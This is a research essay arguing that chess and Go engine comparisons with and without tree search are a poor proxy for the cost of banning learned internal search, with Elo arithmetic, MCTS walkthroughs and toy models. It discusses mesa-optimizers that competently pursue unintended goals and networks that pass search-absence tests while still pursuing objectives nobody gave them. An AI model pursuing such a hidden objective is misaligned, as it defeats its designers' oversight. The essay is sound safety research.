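# Why removing external search is a poor proxy for suppressing learned internal search

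## External search, internal search and the proposals to discourage the second

Search, in artificial intelligence, means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them against a goal and choosing among them. A chess engine searches by trying moves on a virtual board, working through the opponent's replies and comparing the outcomes. In engines that use neural networks, the search is usually an ordinary hand-written program, and the network supplies it with estimates of how good each position is. AI safety researchers have worried that a network could also learn in training to search within its own computation, in pursuit of a goal its designers never intended. Some of them have suggested ways of building networks to prevent this. Nobody has a good estimate of how much that would reduce performance, and the most readily available comparison is between chess engines with and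 without their search programs.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random weights in two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine. Braun then matched it against Stockfish 13, a strong conventional chess engine, held to fixed amounts of search. With 100,000 searches per move, the system reached a rating of 3,251. With the search program off, the system played the network's top choice and reached 1,658, taking 44% of the points from Stockfish limited to 1,000 positions per move. Larger networks can be strong without external search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report a rating of 2,374, on a different scale, for a network of 191 million parameters that picks each move from a single evaluation.

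Switching off the search program leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the network still does the same computation between receiving the position and producing the move, including any internal planning. Such results therefore can't be used to predict how much a network would lose if it were not allowed to plan internally. The rating fell by about 1,600 points and the network still plays decent chess, but neither fact is evidence of whether that loss would be large or tolerable.

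The ratings themselves need a word. Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess, convert the difference between two players into an expected score per game, where a win counts one and a draw one half. In the form that *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) gives, a player rated R₁ facing a player rated R₂ can expect

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.76 per game. Braun's gap of 1,593 points would mean that the searchless version scores about one point in 9,600 games against the version with search. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because Braun rated each version against Stockfish opponents near its own strength. Against a somewhat stronger Stockfish, the same searchless network was rated 1,717.

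The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool changes nothing, and ratings from separate pools cannot be compared directly. A 270-million-parameter network from Google DeepMind, which also plays without tree search, is an example. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in fast games on the website Lichess as 2,895. Its rating on the engine scale that Monroe and colleagues use is 2,299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cautions against mixing the two scales for this reason.

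### Three places where search can happen

The search program in Braun's engine runs the version of Monte Carlo tree search that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used for the chess program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network takes a position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search program keeps a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For each move in the tree, it records the policy probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q from those visits.

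One round begins at the top of the tree, where the program picks the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + N)

Braun sets the constant c to 1.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program has visited the current position 100 times. Capturing a pawn has a probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.20. A quiet king move has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0.15. The capture scores 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 10/61, or 0.32, and the king move scores 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.45. Because the program has hardly examined the king move, it follows that move even though the capture has a higher probability and a higher average value.

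The program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on down the tree, until it reaches a position it has not seen before, where it calls the network. It then passes the new value back up the path, changing the sign at each move because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the new position is worth 0.40 to the player considering the king move, that move's average rises from 0.15 to 0.20 and its count from four to five. If a round finds a dangerous reply to the pawn capture, the capture's average drops and later rounds try other moves. After a preset number of rounds (800 per move when Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero), the program chooses a move based on the visit counts. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

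AlphaZero's search is external because the tree, the counters, the selection rule and an exact simulator of the game are all in hand-written code. The network doesn't need to represent a sequence of moves for the method to work. Stockfish's search is also external, but it evaluates a move by the opponent's best reply, whereas AlphaZero averages over many continuations.

A network that plays without such a tree is usually called "searchless", but the label covers more than one method. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* it means taking the top move from one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Monroe and colleagues also apply it to players that evaluate the position after every legal move, around 20 evaluations by their estimate, and choose the best move. These players already generate and compare candidate moves, one move deep, with a loop outside the network making the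 comparison.

A language model can also search in written reasoning, the intermediate steps it produces as text before an answer. It may write down two approaches to a problem, pursue one until it fails, and return to the other. The procedure is learned, since no outside program directs it, but a person or a monitoring program can read the candidates and the model's evaluations of them. The model runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) and takes the tokens it has already written as input, so writing gives it more computation and lets it reuse earlier partial results.

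The remaining place for search is inside the network, in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute and pass along. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models and many chess networks, information in a single forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. NicholasKees and janus (2022) argue in *Searching for Search* that this puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps, and that because layers do not share weights, a routine that search needs repeatedly, such as an evaluation function, would have to develop separately in each layer that uses it. Recurrent networks are less limited because they apply the same weights repeatedly and keep a state from one step to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player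 pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network makes three passes of computation before every move and carries its state forward to the next.

### Mesa-optimizers and how to avoid them

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard statement of the safety concern about internal search, and supplied its vocabulary, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A training procedure is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible network weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta").

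Programmers specify the training objective, but the mesa-optimizer's objective is whatever happened to produce good scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where all the doors are red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may steer capably to the wrong thing. An agent with fixed habits might simply fail in the new maze. The particular worry about a searching agent is that it could remain competent there but pursue the wrong goal.

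"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by what it achieves. Its example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle, but no process inside the cap considers ways of doing so; a person did that when designing it. Similarly, two chess programs could return the same move in every position while only one is an optimizer, so a program's rating, with or without tree search, cannot show whether it is an optimizer.

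The paper also examines which features of a task or training method make mesa-optimizers more or less likely, and several of its answers amount to design proposals. These proposals rest on theoretical argument, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise are poorly understood.

One proposal for discouraging internal search is to penalise computation time. Search at run time takes a lot of computation, so a penalty should push training towards working out heuristics in advance. A heuristic is a learned rule that leads from a situation to an action without considering consequences case by case. A preference for short programs encourages search instead. Listing every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general path-finding routine, so a training process that strongly favours compact solutions could arrive at the routine even if it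 only ever sees one maze.

A network that can save intermediate results may spread a long search over many steps, whereas one that can't has to finish the search before it produces its output. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that memory favours mesa-optimizers, so limiting what passes between steps is another way to discourage them.

They also suggest restricting tasks: many narrow systems in place of one general system. A small model lies behind this. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Let N be the number of different situations, each needing its own policy. If the network does x bits of searching at run time, and training has to spend f(x) bits to build that ability, then each situation receives

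(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training divides its work among all N situations, while a search at run time works only on the situation at hand. An extra bit of run-time search is therefore worth adding as long as it requires fewer than N extra bits of work in training. A narrow task reaches this limit early, but in a very varied one almost any ability to search is worth building.

The model can also be used to calculate what is lost by suppressing internal search, although Hubinger and colleagues do not do this. Without run-time search each situation receives P/N, so the loss is x − f(x)/N, taking x at its best value and f(0) as zero. This loss grows with N. If the model is roughly right, a ban on internal search loses little in narrow tasks, where there was little pressure towards it anyway, and loses more in the varied settings where people most want capable systems. Hubinger and colleagues call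 it a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that the difficulty of building a searcher hardly depends on the environment.

The paper's last proposal is for designers to build in an explicit search procedure, such as Monte Carlo tree search, and have the network supply only the objective for it. The network should then have less to gain from searching internally, but the paper reports no experiment that tests this.

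### What would count as internal search

Real networks may have some ingredients of search and lack others. Four properties, in rising order of strictness, separate the cases that matter:

1. Representation: the activations carry information about future moves, words or states.
2. Causation: that information helps to produce the present output.
3. Comparison: the network represents more than one option and weighs them against each other.
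4. Objective: something inside the network that stands for a goal decides the comparison.

Published definitions of planning and search differ in how much they require. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a language model plans when its representation of a future word causes it to write that word later and also shapes the text before it. In completing "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should cause the model to choose "an" over "a" and then to write "accountant". The model need not have considered "bookkeeper". This definition describes look-ahead, which means representing future moves or words and using them to choose the present one. Bush and colleagues have a stricter definition, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The definition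 of a mesa-optimizer adds the requirement of an explicit objective.

To test for representation, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read specific information from a network's activations, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box. A powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues train comparison probes on the bare board. A probe may also detect something other than its intended target. NicholasKees and janus note that a probe for the king's safety could be picking up how many pieces are left. And the network may never use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future tokens from its activations even though the model does no planning.

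Showing that a feature causes a change in a network's output requires intervening on the network. Ablation means switching off part of a trained network, for instance by setting a feature's activity to zero, and measuring what changes. Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the output changes to match. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a probe, but features depend on one another, so it is hard to alter what a network encodes about the king's safety without disturbing much else. Negative results are also weak evidence, because the network may store candidate moves in a form that the method can't detect.

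Three simple systems show what the properties do and do not capture. The first is a lookup table that stores a complete route for each of a million mazes. In a sense it satisfies representation and causation, since it contains the whole route and changing an entry changes the agent's path. But it compares nothing and has no objective. Whoever filled in the table did the searching, and Hubinger and colleagues do not count such tables as mesa-optimizers. On the stored mazes, though, it behaves exactly like a path-finding program.

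Whether a policy searches internally is harder to determine when it was trained to copy a planner. This training is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network or of a search. AlphaZero's training depends on it. One term of the training loss, −π·log p, shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the distribution π produced by the tree search. Monroe and colleagues likewise trained their chess network on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. The loss measures only agreement with the search. A network could achieve that agreement through a large stock of patterns that predict what a search would find, through a compressed search of its own, or through some mixture, and neither the training method nor the playing strength is enough to determine which. This uncertainty complicates efforts to suppress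 internal search because many of the networks in "searchless" comparisons were trained this way.

Another hypothetical network spreads path values over a grid. The exit of a maze holds the number 0, and every other open square starts with a very large number. At each update, every open square except the exit takes a value one higher than the smallest number among its neighbours. After one update the squares next to the exit hold 1, after two the squares beyond them hold 2, and eventually each square holds its distance from the exit. The agent steps to whichever neighbour has the lowest number, so the falling numbers trace a route, and altering them redirects the agent. The network compares values at every square but never compares two complete routes. Distance to the exit serves as the objective, and moving the 0 to another square redirects the whole system. All four properties are present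 in some form, and it would be odd to call this a heuristic, although a strict reader might object that no candidate plan ever appears. The closest real example is the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, in which fragments of a route grow from the boxes and the targets at the same time.

The grid also illustrates the proposals about time and memory. A route of 30 squares needs 30 updates. A network with 20 layers and one update per layer cannot finish these in a single pass, but a recurrent network that keeps its numbers between moves can finish them over several moves.

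### Whether "search" is the right category

NicholasKees and janus doubt that anyone has a clear idea of what learned search would look like. Monte Carlo tree search qualifies, but people disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, do. Human problem-solving fits the textbook picture badly. A chess player who notices a threat rules out every plan that ignores it without examining those plans individually. If a network searches this way, it considers threats and other constraints, and an experimenter who looks for candidate moves in its activations may find none. Defining search as whatever narrows a huge space of possibilities to a few is too broad, because it includes image classifiers, which reduce a photograph to a label and aren't what people worried about mesa-optimizers have in mind. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for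 a target that can change while the rest of the machinery stays the same, as with the 0 on the grid.

There are also reasons to expect trained networks to do little search. A program that searches by brute force may be short, but it is slow, and a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Examining bad options leaves less of it for better rules for recognising good ones. Better rules also reduce the number of options that need examining. As a player gets better at judging which moves deserve attention, it needs to examine five, then two, then only one, at which point it is no longer searching. On this view, search and heuristics differ by degree, and training will tend towards heuristics when computation is tightly limited. The argument seems sound, but it does not establish how far a given network has moved towards heuristics, and comparing a few well-chosen options may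 still be worth the computation.

How much capability a ban on search would remove depends on how search is defined. If search means enumerating complete plans, a network could comply and still reason over constraints towards a goal of its own, so the ban might remove little capability and provide little protection. If search means any flexible pursuit of a goal, the ban covers most of what makes a capable system useful. Between these definitions, a ban could remove comparison but leave look-ahead, or remove both, and there is no reason to expect the same loss of capability in each case. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce such an objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either sufficient or necessary. If it is not necessary, a network could pass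 every test for the absence of search and still pursue an objective that nobody gave it.

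## The cost that is measured and the cost the proposals would incur

If designers can agree on a definition of internal search and tell whether a network does it, the performance lost by banning it is the gap between the best network that is allowed to search internally and the best one that isn't. Comparisons of chess engines with and without external tree search measure a different gap.

Let V(e,i) be the best performance achievable by a network with a fixed size, training data and training budget. Here e is 1 if an external search program runs during play and 0 otherwise, and i is 1 if the network is allowed to search internally and 0 otherwise. A network with i = 1 doesn't have to search, since its weights may be more useful for something else.

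| | Internal search allowed | Internal search denied |
|---|---|---|
| **External search on** | V(1,1): a full engine | V(1,0): empty |
| **External search off** | V(0,1): a searchless network | V(0,0): empty |

The published comparisons fill only the left-hand column. The cost they measure, the cost of removing external search, is

V(1,1) − V(0,1)

A developer who bans internal search in a system that has no external search program would instead lose

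V(0,1) − V(0,0)

A developer who suppresses learned internal search but keeps an external program, as in the proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to build tree search in by hand, would lose V(1,1) − V(1,0) in performance. Calculating this cost, or the cost to a developer who keeps no external program, requires measuring performance with internal search suppressed. Better measurements of systems with internal search intact can't replace that.

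Even the left-hand column is only roughly right. V(0,1) stands for the best network for playing without search, but the usual comparison takes a network trained to work with a search program and switches the program off. *Beyond Search-Imitation* gives two reasons why such a network may fall short of the best one. The network learned to predict how often a tree search visits each move, which is only a noisy guide to the move that wins most often without search. It also learned from positions that arise when both sides search, whereas a weaker searchless player gets into different positions. About two thousand steps of further training on the network's own searchless games raised its accuracy on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. The shortfall therefore looks small for that network, but any shortfall makes the measured cost too high.

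The measured cost also depends on how long the search program runs. In Braun's experiments, it roughly doubles from 798 Elo points when the full engine gets 100 searches per move to 1,593 when it gets 100,000. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a gain of only about 310 points for another chess network, ChessLFM, whose search takes 30 times as long per move as playing without it. V(0,1) − V(0,0) would not change with search time because it involves no external search.

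### How the two costs add up

Adding the measured cost to the cost of banning internal search in a searchless network gives

[V(1,1) − V(0,1)] + [V(0,1) − V(0,0)] = V(1,1) − V(0,0)

When the measured and unmeasured costs are added, the searchless network's performance cancels out, leaving the total cost of denying both kinds of search. If V(1,1) and V(0,0) stay fixed, each point the searchless network gains lowers the measured cost by one point and raises the unmeasured cost by one. A stronger searchless network would then lose more from a ban on internal search, so its strength does not show that AI systems can manage without search.

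One can reply that V(0,0) won't stay fixed, because whatever makes a searchless network stronger may also improve its heuristics, and better heuristics raise V(0,0) too. For example, Monroe and colleagues gave their chess network a way of relating squares that adapts to the position on the board. In small test networks of about four million parameters, this added 83 Elo points compared with fixed labels for the squares. The change could have helped the networks recognise patterns, look ahead, or both. If the whole gain came from heuristics, V(0,1) and V(0,0) would rise together and the cost of a ban would stay the same. I think this reply is right, so a strong searchless network isn't evidence that a ban would have a high cost either.

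V(0,0) may also be close to V(0,1), because internal search competes with heuristics for a fixed amount of computation. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* adds that gradient descent does not favour short programs strongly enough to offset this disadvantage. If so, the best network would hardly search even if allowed to, and a ban would barely reduce performance. The essay applies this conclusion only to search and accepts that training may still produce goal-directed behaviour in other ways.

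The measured cost does provide a lower bound. Any network that does no internal search is also among the networks permitted when internal search is allowed, so V(0,1) is at least as high as V(0,0). It follows that

V(1,1) − V(0,0) ≥ V(1,1) − V(0,1)

Removing both external and internal search therefore reduces performance at least as much as removing external search alone. This lower bound is useful to anyone considering a system with neither, provided the searchless network in the comparison is close to the best available. However, the comparison does not show that banning internal search alone would reduce performance at all.

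### An example with invented ratings

Suppose an engine with both kinds of search is rated 3,500 and the best searchless network is rated 2,900. The first figure is close to the 3,444 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The measured cost is then 600 rating points, and the searchless network can expect to score about 0.03 points per game against the full engine.

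Suppose these ratings are the same in two worlds. In world A, the searchless network relies almost entirely on heuristics, and the best network without internal search is rated 2,800. Banning internal search would lower the rating by 100 points, and the restricted network would still score about 0.36 points per game against the unrestricted one. In world B, the searchless network depends heavily on internal search, and the best network without it is rated 1,500. The ban would lower the rating by 1,400 points, and the restricted network would score about one point in 3,160 games.

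| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing external search | 600 | 600 |
| Cost of banning internal search, with no external search | 100 | 1,400 |
| Cost of denying both | 700 | 2,000 |

As an estimate, the measured 600 points would be six times too high in world A and 800 points too low in world B. More games between the engine and the searchless network would not help, because the results would be the same in both worlds.

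If researchers in world B then found a searchless network rated 3,300, with the other ratings unchanged, the measured rating loss from removing external search would fall from 600 points to 200. External search would seem to matter much less, but the loss from banning internal search would have risen from 1,400 points to 1,800.

### What the comparison would have to assume

Using the measured cost as a proxy means giving the two filled cells new roles. The engine with its search program stands in for a network that searches internally, and the searchless network stands in for one that does not. For this to work, four things have to be true:

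1. The searchless network owes nothing to search in its training.
2. It does no internal search when it plays.
3. External and internal search are worth about the same.
4. Switching off a program is comparable to removing a learned computation.

If the best unrestricted searchless network did no internal search, V(0,1) would equal V(0,0), and banning internal search would have no cost. The proxy gives a larger cost only if we assume some other network of the same size whose internal search is as useful as the engine's tree search. Nobody has shown that such a network exists.

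The strong searchless chess networks clearly benefited from search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, all the networks in this line of work learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher. Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that the type of network used to produce the training games made almost no difference to their own networks' strength. They concluded that the strength of the searching teacher mattered far more than the network inside it.

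*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much search contributes to training in MuZero, separately from its contribution in the final test. MuZero is a DeepMind program that runs a hand-written tree search over a learned model of its environment. It uses this search to produce targets for the network to learn from, to choose actions during training and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues turned these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated physical control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

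| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7% |
| Producing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both uses in training, but not the final test | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training and the final test | 100% |

Switching off search only for the final test caused a loss of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 53 when search was restricted throughout. Both restricted agents play without search, so either could be called "searchless". A ban on internal search could still allow learning from external search, so the smaller loss may be the relevant one for a developer with a good simulator. The chess results provide little evidence of how well a searchless network would do where no simulator or searching teacher is available.

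Searchless networks may also do some search internally. *Beyond Search-Imitation* cites evidence of learned look-ahead in Leela's chess networks. This evidence does not show that the networks search, but it makes it unsafe to assume that they do not.

The last assumption leaves out a difference in how the two kinds of search are attached to the network. A search program only calls the network from outside, so the network can go on doing the same thing when the program is gone. A learned search has no such boundary, so cutting it out may damage other computations that use the same parts of the network, which would exaggerate the performance loss. Training a new network under the ban would give heuristics a chance to replace the search. V(0,0) is defined as the best performance available under the ban, so it refers to that new network.

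The comparison might still help rank tasks by how much a ban on internal search would harm performance, though even the ranking can be wrong. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules are enough for perfect play, so neither kind of search adds anything to a good network. In a game where looking ahead matters a lot, both might help greatly. Hamrick and colleagues found that search in the final test gave a large benefit only in small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. It added little in Sokoban, the puzzle in which Bush and colleagues found a different network planning internally. Ranking tasks by the benefit of external search would therefore put Sokoban among those where a ban would do little harm to performance, which could be a mistake.

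### Substitutes or complements

If external and internal search were worth the same, the searchless network would sit exactly halfway between V(1,1) and V(0,0). There is no theoretical reason to expect this. The value of one kind of search may also depend on whether the other is present, which the following difference captures:

D = [V(1,1) − V(1,0)] − [V(0,1) − V(0,0)]

The first bracket is the value of internal search with an external program running, and the second is its value without one. The two kinds of search are substitutes if D is negative, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if D is positive.

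World B can illustrate both cases. Suppose that adding tree search to the network rated 1,500 raises its rating to 3,400. A ban on internal search then lowers the rating of an engine that keeps its tree search by only 100 points, compared with 1,400 for a searchless network. If tree search raises the same network only to 1,800, the ban lowers the engine's rating by 1,700 points, because the engine can't make good use of such a poor network.

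Hubinger and colleagues expect built-in search to substitute for learned search, which is why they propose building it in by hand. They also suggest that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, given reasonable limits on computation. If they are right, banning learned search would do little harm to the play of engines but would substantially weaken searchless networks. Strong play by a searchless network would then be a sign of internal search, contrary to the assumption behind the proxy. They offer no experiment for either conjecture, and a large enough collection of heuristics might also play well.

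Some results are consistent with external search substituting for internal search. Monroe and colleagues compared their network with an older one of similar size. Without external search, the new network was 278 points stronger. Inside the full Leela engine, its advantage was 105 to 112 points, depending on the thinking time. This may be because tree search finds many of the good moves that the older network misses by itself. However, the two gaps come from different pools of players, and about half of the games between the full engines were draws. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the new network's advantage came from internal search.

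*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found a similar trade-off in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes and varied how much tree search they used in play. On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much in play. This held until the tree contained only a single position. Training can therefore substitute for external search, at least in Hex. The extra training may have produced better heuristics or more internal search, and Jones's measurements don't distinguish between them.

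Evidence also suggests that external search needs a good network. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of following the network's preferences. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse than if it had followed the network's policy with no search. They suggest that the breadth-first search relied on the network's value estimates for actions it would rarely take, where those estimates were unreliable. External search and a good network are therefore complements, but the network might help the search just as much through good heuristics as through internal planning.

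Both effects could occur in the same engine. Looking three moves ahead from the current position may only repeat what the tree search is about to find, but doing so from the edge of the tree reaches positions the program has not examined. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tree's size and how far the network can look ahead. None of these experiments varies internal search while holding the network's other abilities fixed, so the sign of D is unknown.

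### The missing cost in a toy model

The toy model in "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates how the loss from a ban on internal search might vary between tasks. In that model, training has P bits to divide among N situations, and it uses f(x) of them if it builds a network that can do x bits of search in each. A ban therefore loses x − f(x)/N bits per situation. For example, take invented values of P = 10,000, x = 20 and f(x) = 500, and suppose the only choice is between this search and none.

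| Number of situations, N | Bits without search | Bits with search | Cost of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 970 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 115 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20.95 | 19.95 |

With ten situations, x − f(x)/N is −30. Search would make the network worse, so the best unrestricted network does not search and a ban has no effect on it. Search helps only when there are more than 25 situations, because it takes 500 bits of training to produce 20 bits of search. With 100 situations, the ban removes 15 of 115 bits, or 13%. With 10,000 situations, it removes about 95%.

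The model has no external search, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a program contributes y further bits in every situation, whatever the network does. Removing the program loses y bits, and banning internal search still loses x − f(x)/N. The person running the program chooses y, which is unrelated to the loss from banning internal search. This version also makes D zero by construction. If the program and the network often rule out the same bad options, their bits overlap and the two become substitutes.

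The model's simplifications affect the result in different directions:

- **Every situation needs a completely different policy.** In practice, a rule learned in one chess position helps in many others. That makes the effective N smaller and a ban cheaper. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as one situation.
- **The cost of building a search, f(x), does not depend on the task.** A useful search needs to know which options are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. Learning this may be much harder in a varied environment, so f(x) may grow with N.
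- **Training finds the best amount of search.** Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be of no use. If training can't reach a searching network, a ban costs nothing.
- **Running the search takes nothing away from heuristics.** If it displaced h bits of heuristics in each situation, the cost of a ban would fall to x − h − f(x)/N. With 100 situations, h = 15 would reduce it to zero.

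The model also treats the bits supplied by training as proportional to the number of training steps. Jones's results in Hex suggest that this overstates how much training adds, although Jones explains the trade-off much as the toy model does, by the number of cases each kind of computation has to cover. Suppose that searching n positions supplies log₂ n bits. Cutting the search by a factor of 15 then loses about 3.9 bits, which the model would replace with 3.9 × N extra bits of training, however much training the network has already had. Jones found that each such cut required ten times as much training. If internal search behaves like external search here, the model underestimates what a heavily trained network would lose under a ban.

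## What is taken away when a game engine plays without search

Playing without search is a fair proxy for a lack of search only if, among other things, the network's training did not depend on search. Games are a good place to check this, because developers usually publish how they trained their networks. In the best-known comparisons, they removed search only during play, from networks that had been trained on the results of search.

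### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a tournament that included two versions of it. The full program ran a tree search for five seconds per move and reached a rating of 5,185. The raw network played the move with the highest probability and reached 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the raw network would score one point in about 211,000 games against the full program.

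The raw network lacked only the tree search during play. It had the same weights as the full program, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play in which a tree search guided both sides' moves. It still played respectably, finishing only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and ran its own tree search on 176 graphics processors in the same tournament. With that gap, the raw network would be expected to win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

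The 2,130 points therefore measure how much five seconds of search helped a network that had trained with search, not how well the same design would play if search had never contributed to its training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games by human experts. It predicted expert moves better, but the self-play version overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Both networks played with tree search, and human experts also look ahead, so this experiment changed the source of the training games without removing search from the training.

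### How search results get into the weights

AlphaGo Zero's training repeated a cycle of four steps:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program ran a tree search with the latest network and counted the visits to each move. In a shorter training run of three days, each search had 1,600 rounds.
2. The program converted the visit counts into probabilities π, used them to choose a move, and stored the position and π. When the game ended, it added the winner.
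3. Training adjusted the weights to bring the network's own move probabilities p closer to π, and its value estimate closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search then finds a strong continuation after the third move, and its 1,600 rounds visit the moves 400, 160 and 1,040 times. The training targets are the moves' shares of those visits, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The move part of the training loss, −π·log p, starts at 1.74 for this position and would fall to its minimum of 0.86 if the network matched the targets exactly. The network would then choose the third move in one forward pass. Switching off the search program afterwards wouldn't change that choice, because training has already stored the result of the search in the weights.

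The effect can build up over several rounds. If every search looked exactly four moves ahead and the network learned the results perfectly, then after one round it would recognise any forced win up to four moves away. The next searches would end in positions that the network already evaluates correctly, so they would find wins up to eight moves away. After five rounds, the network would recognise wins up to 20 moves away in a single evaluation, although no search had looked more than four moves ahead. Real searches have no fixed depth and real networks learn imperfectly, but training relies on the same mechanism. The search usually selects much stronger moves than the network alone, the network learns to match them, and the next search uses the improved network.

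### Learning from a searching teacher

In AlphaGo Zero, the network that learned from the search also guided it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used a separate engine, Stockfish 16, as the teacher. They ran it for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, to estimate the chance of winning after each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a loop outside the network runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

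The finished player has no tree search of its own, but the labels it learned from all came from a search. In games against humans and bots, Stockfish also chose some of the moves. The network has no record of its earlier moves, and several moves may receive the top score in a winning position, so it could switch back and forth between two winning plans without completing either. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when all five had a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The rule applied only to games that were practically won, but it means the play behind the published ratings was not entirely free of search.

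The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. It must have learned something that carries over to new positions, rather than just memorising Stockfish's answers.

One of the paper's side experiments bears on whether this includes internal search. A search spread over a transformer's layers should benefit from more layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. The dip at four layers suggests that the individual figures are noisy. Depth clearly helps up to a point, but this is about as compatible with heuristics as with internal search, because more layers also allow more elaborate pattern recognition.

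Chessformer, designed by Monroe and colleagues, is the current version of this approach and uses Leela Chess Zero as the teacher. Leela normally improves through a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's, in which generating the games takes by far the most computation. Monroe and colleagues skipped that step by reusing games from an April 2024 Leela training run, keeping only those played after the engine's strength had levelled off. The search in those games was guided by a network of 100 million parameters. The new network is nearly twice as large and became stronger than the one that guided the search.

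Without tree search, the new network is rated 2,374 when it chooses a move from one evaluation and 2,466 when a loop compares the positions after each legal move. The one-evaluation player is rated 75 points higher than the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues and uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Both networks lack search only during play.

With tree search switched back on, Chessformer networks have made Leela one of the strongest engines in the world. Versions of Leela with these networks beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout cup and won two other tournaments with about 40 entrants each. We can't tell from these wins how much strength the network loses without search, because Monroe and colleagues did not rate full engines and searchless players in the same pool.

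### Self-play without search

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Szymon Miłosz, Piotr Duch and Szymon Grabowski had the released Chessformer network play against itself without tree search, 1,024 games at a time, to correct the mismatch between imitating a search and playing without one. The network evaluated each position once, and the program sampled a move from the resulting probabilities.

The training signal is the change in the network's value estimate. If v(s) is the expected score of the player to move in position s, on a scale from 0 to 1, a move that leads to position s′ has the advantage

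A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

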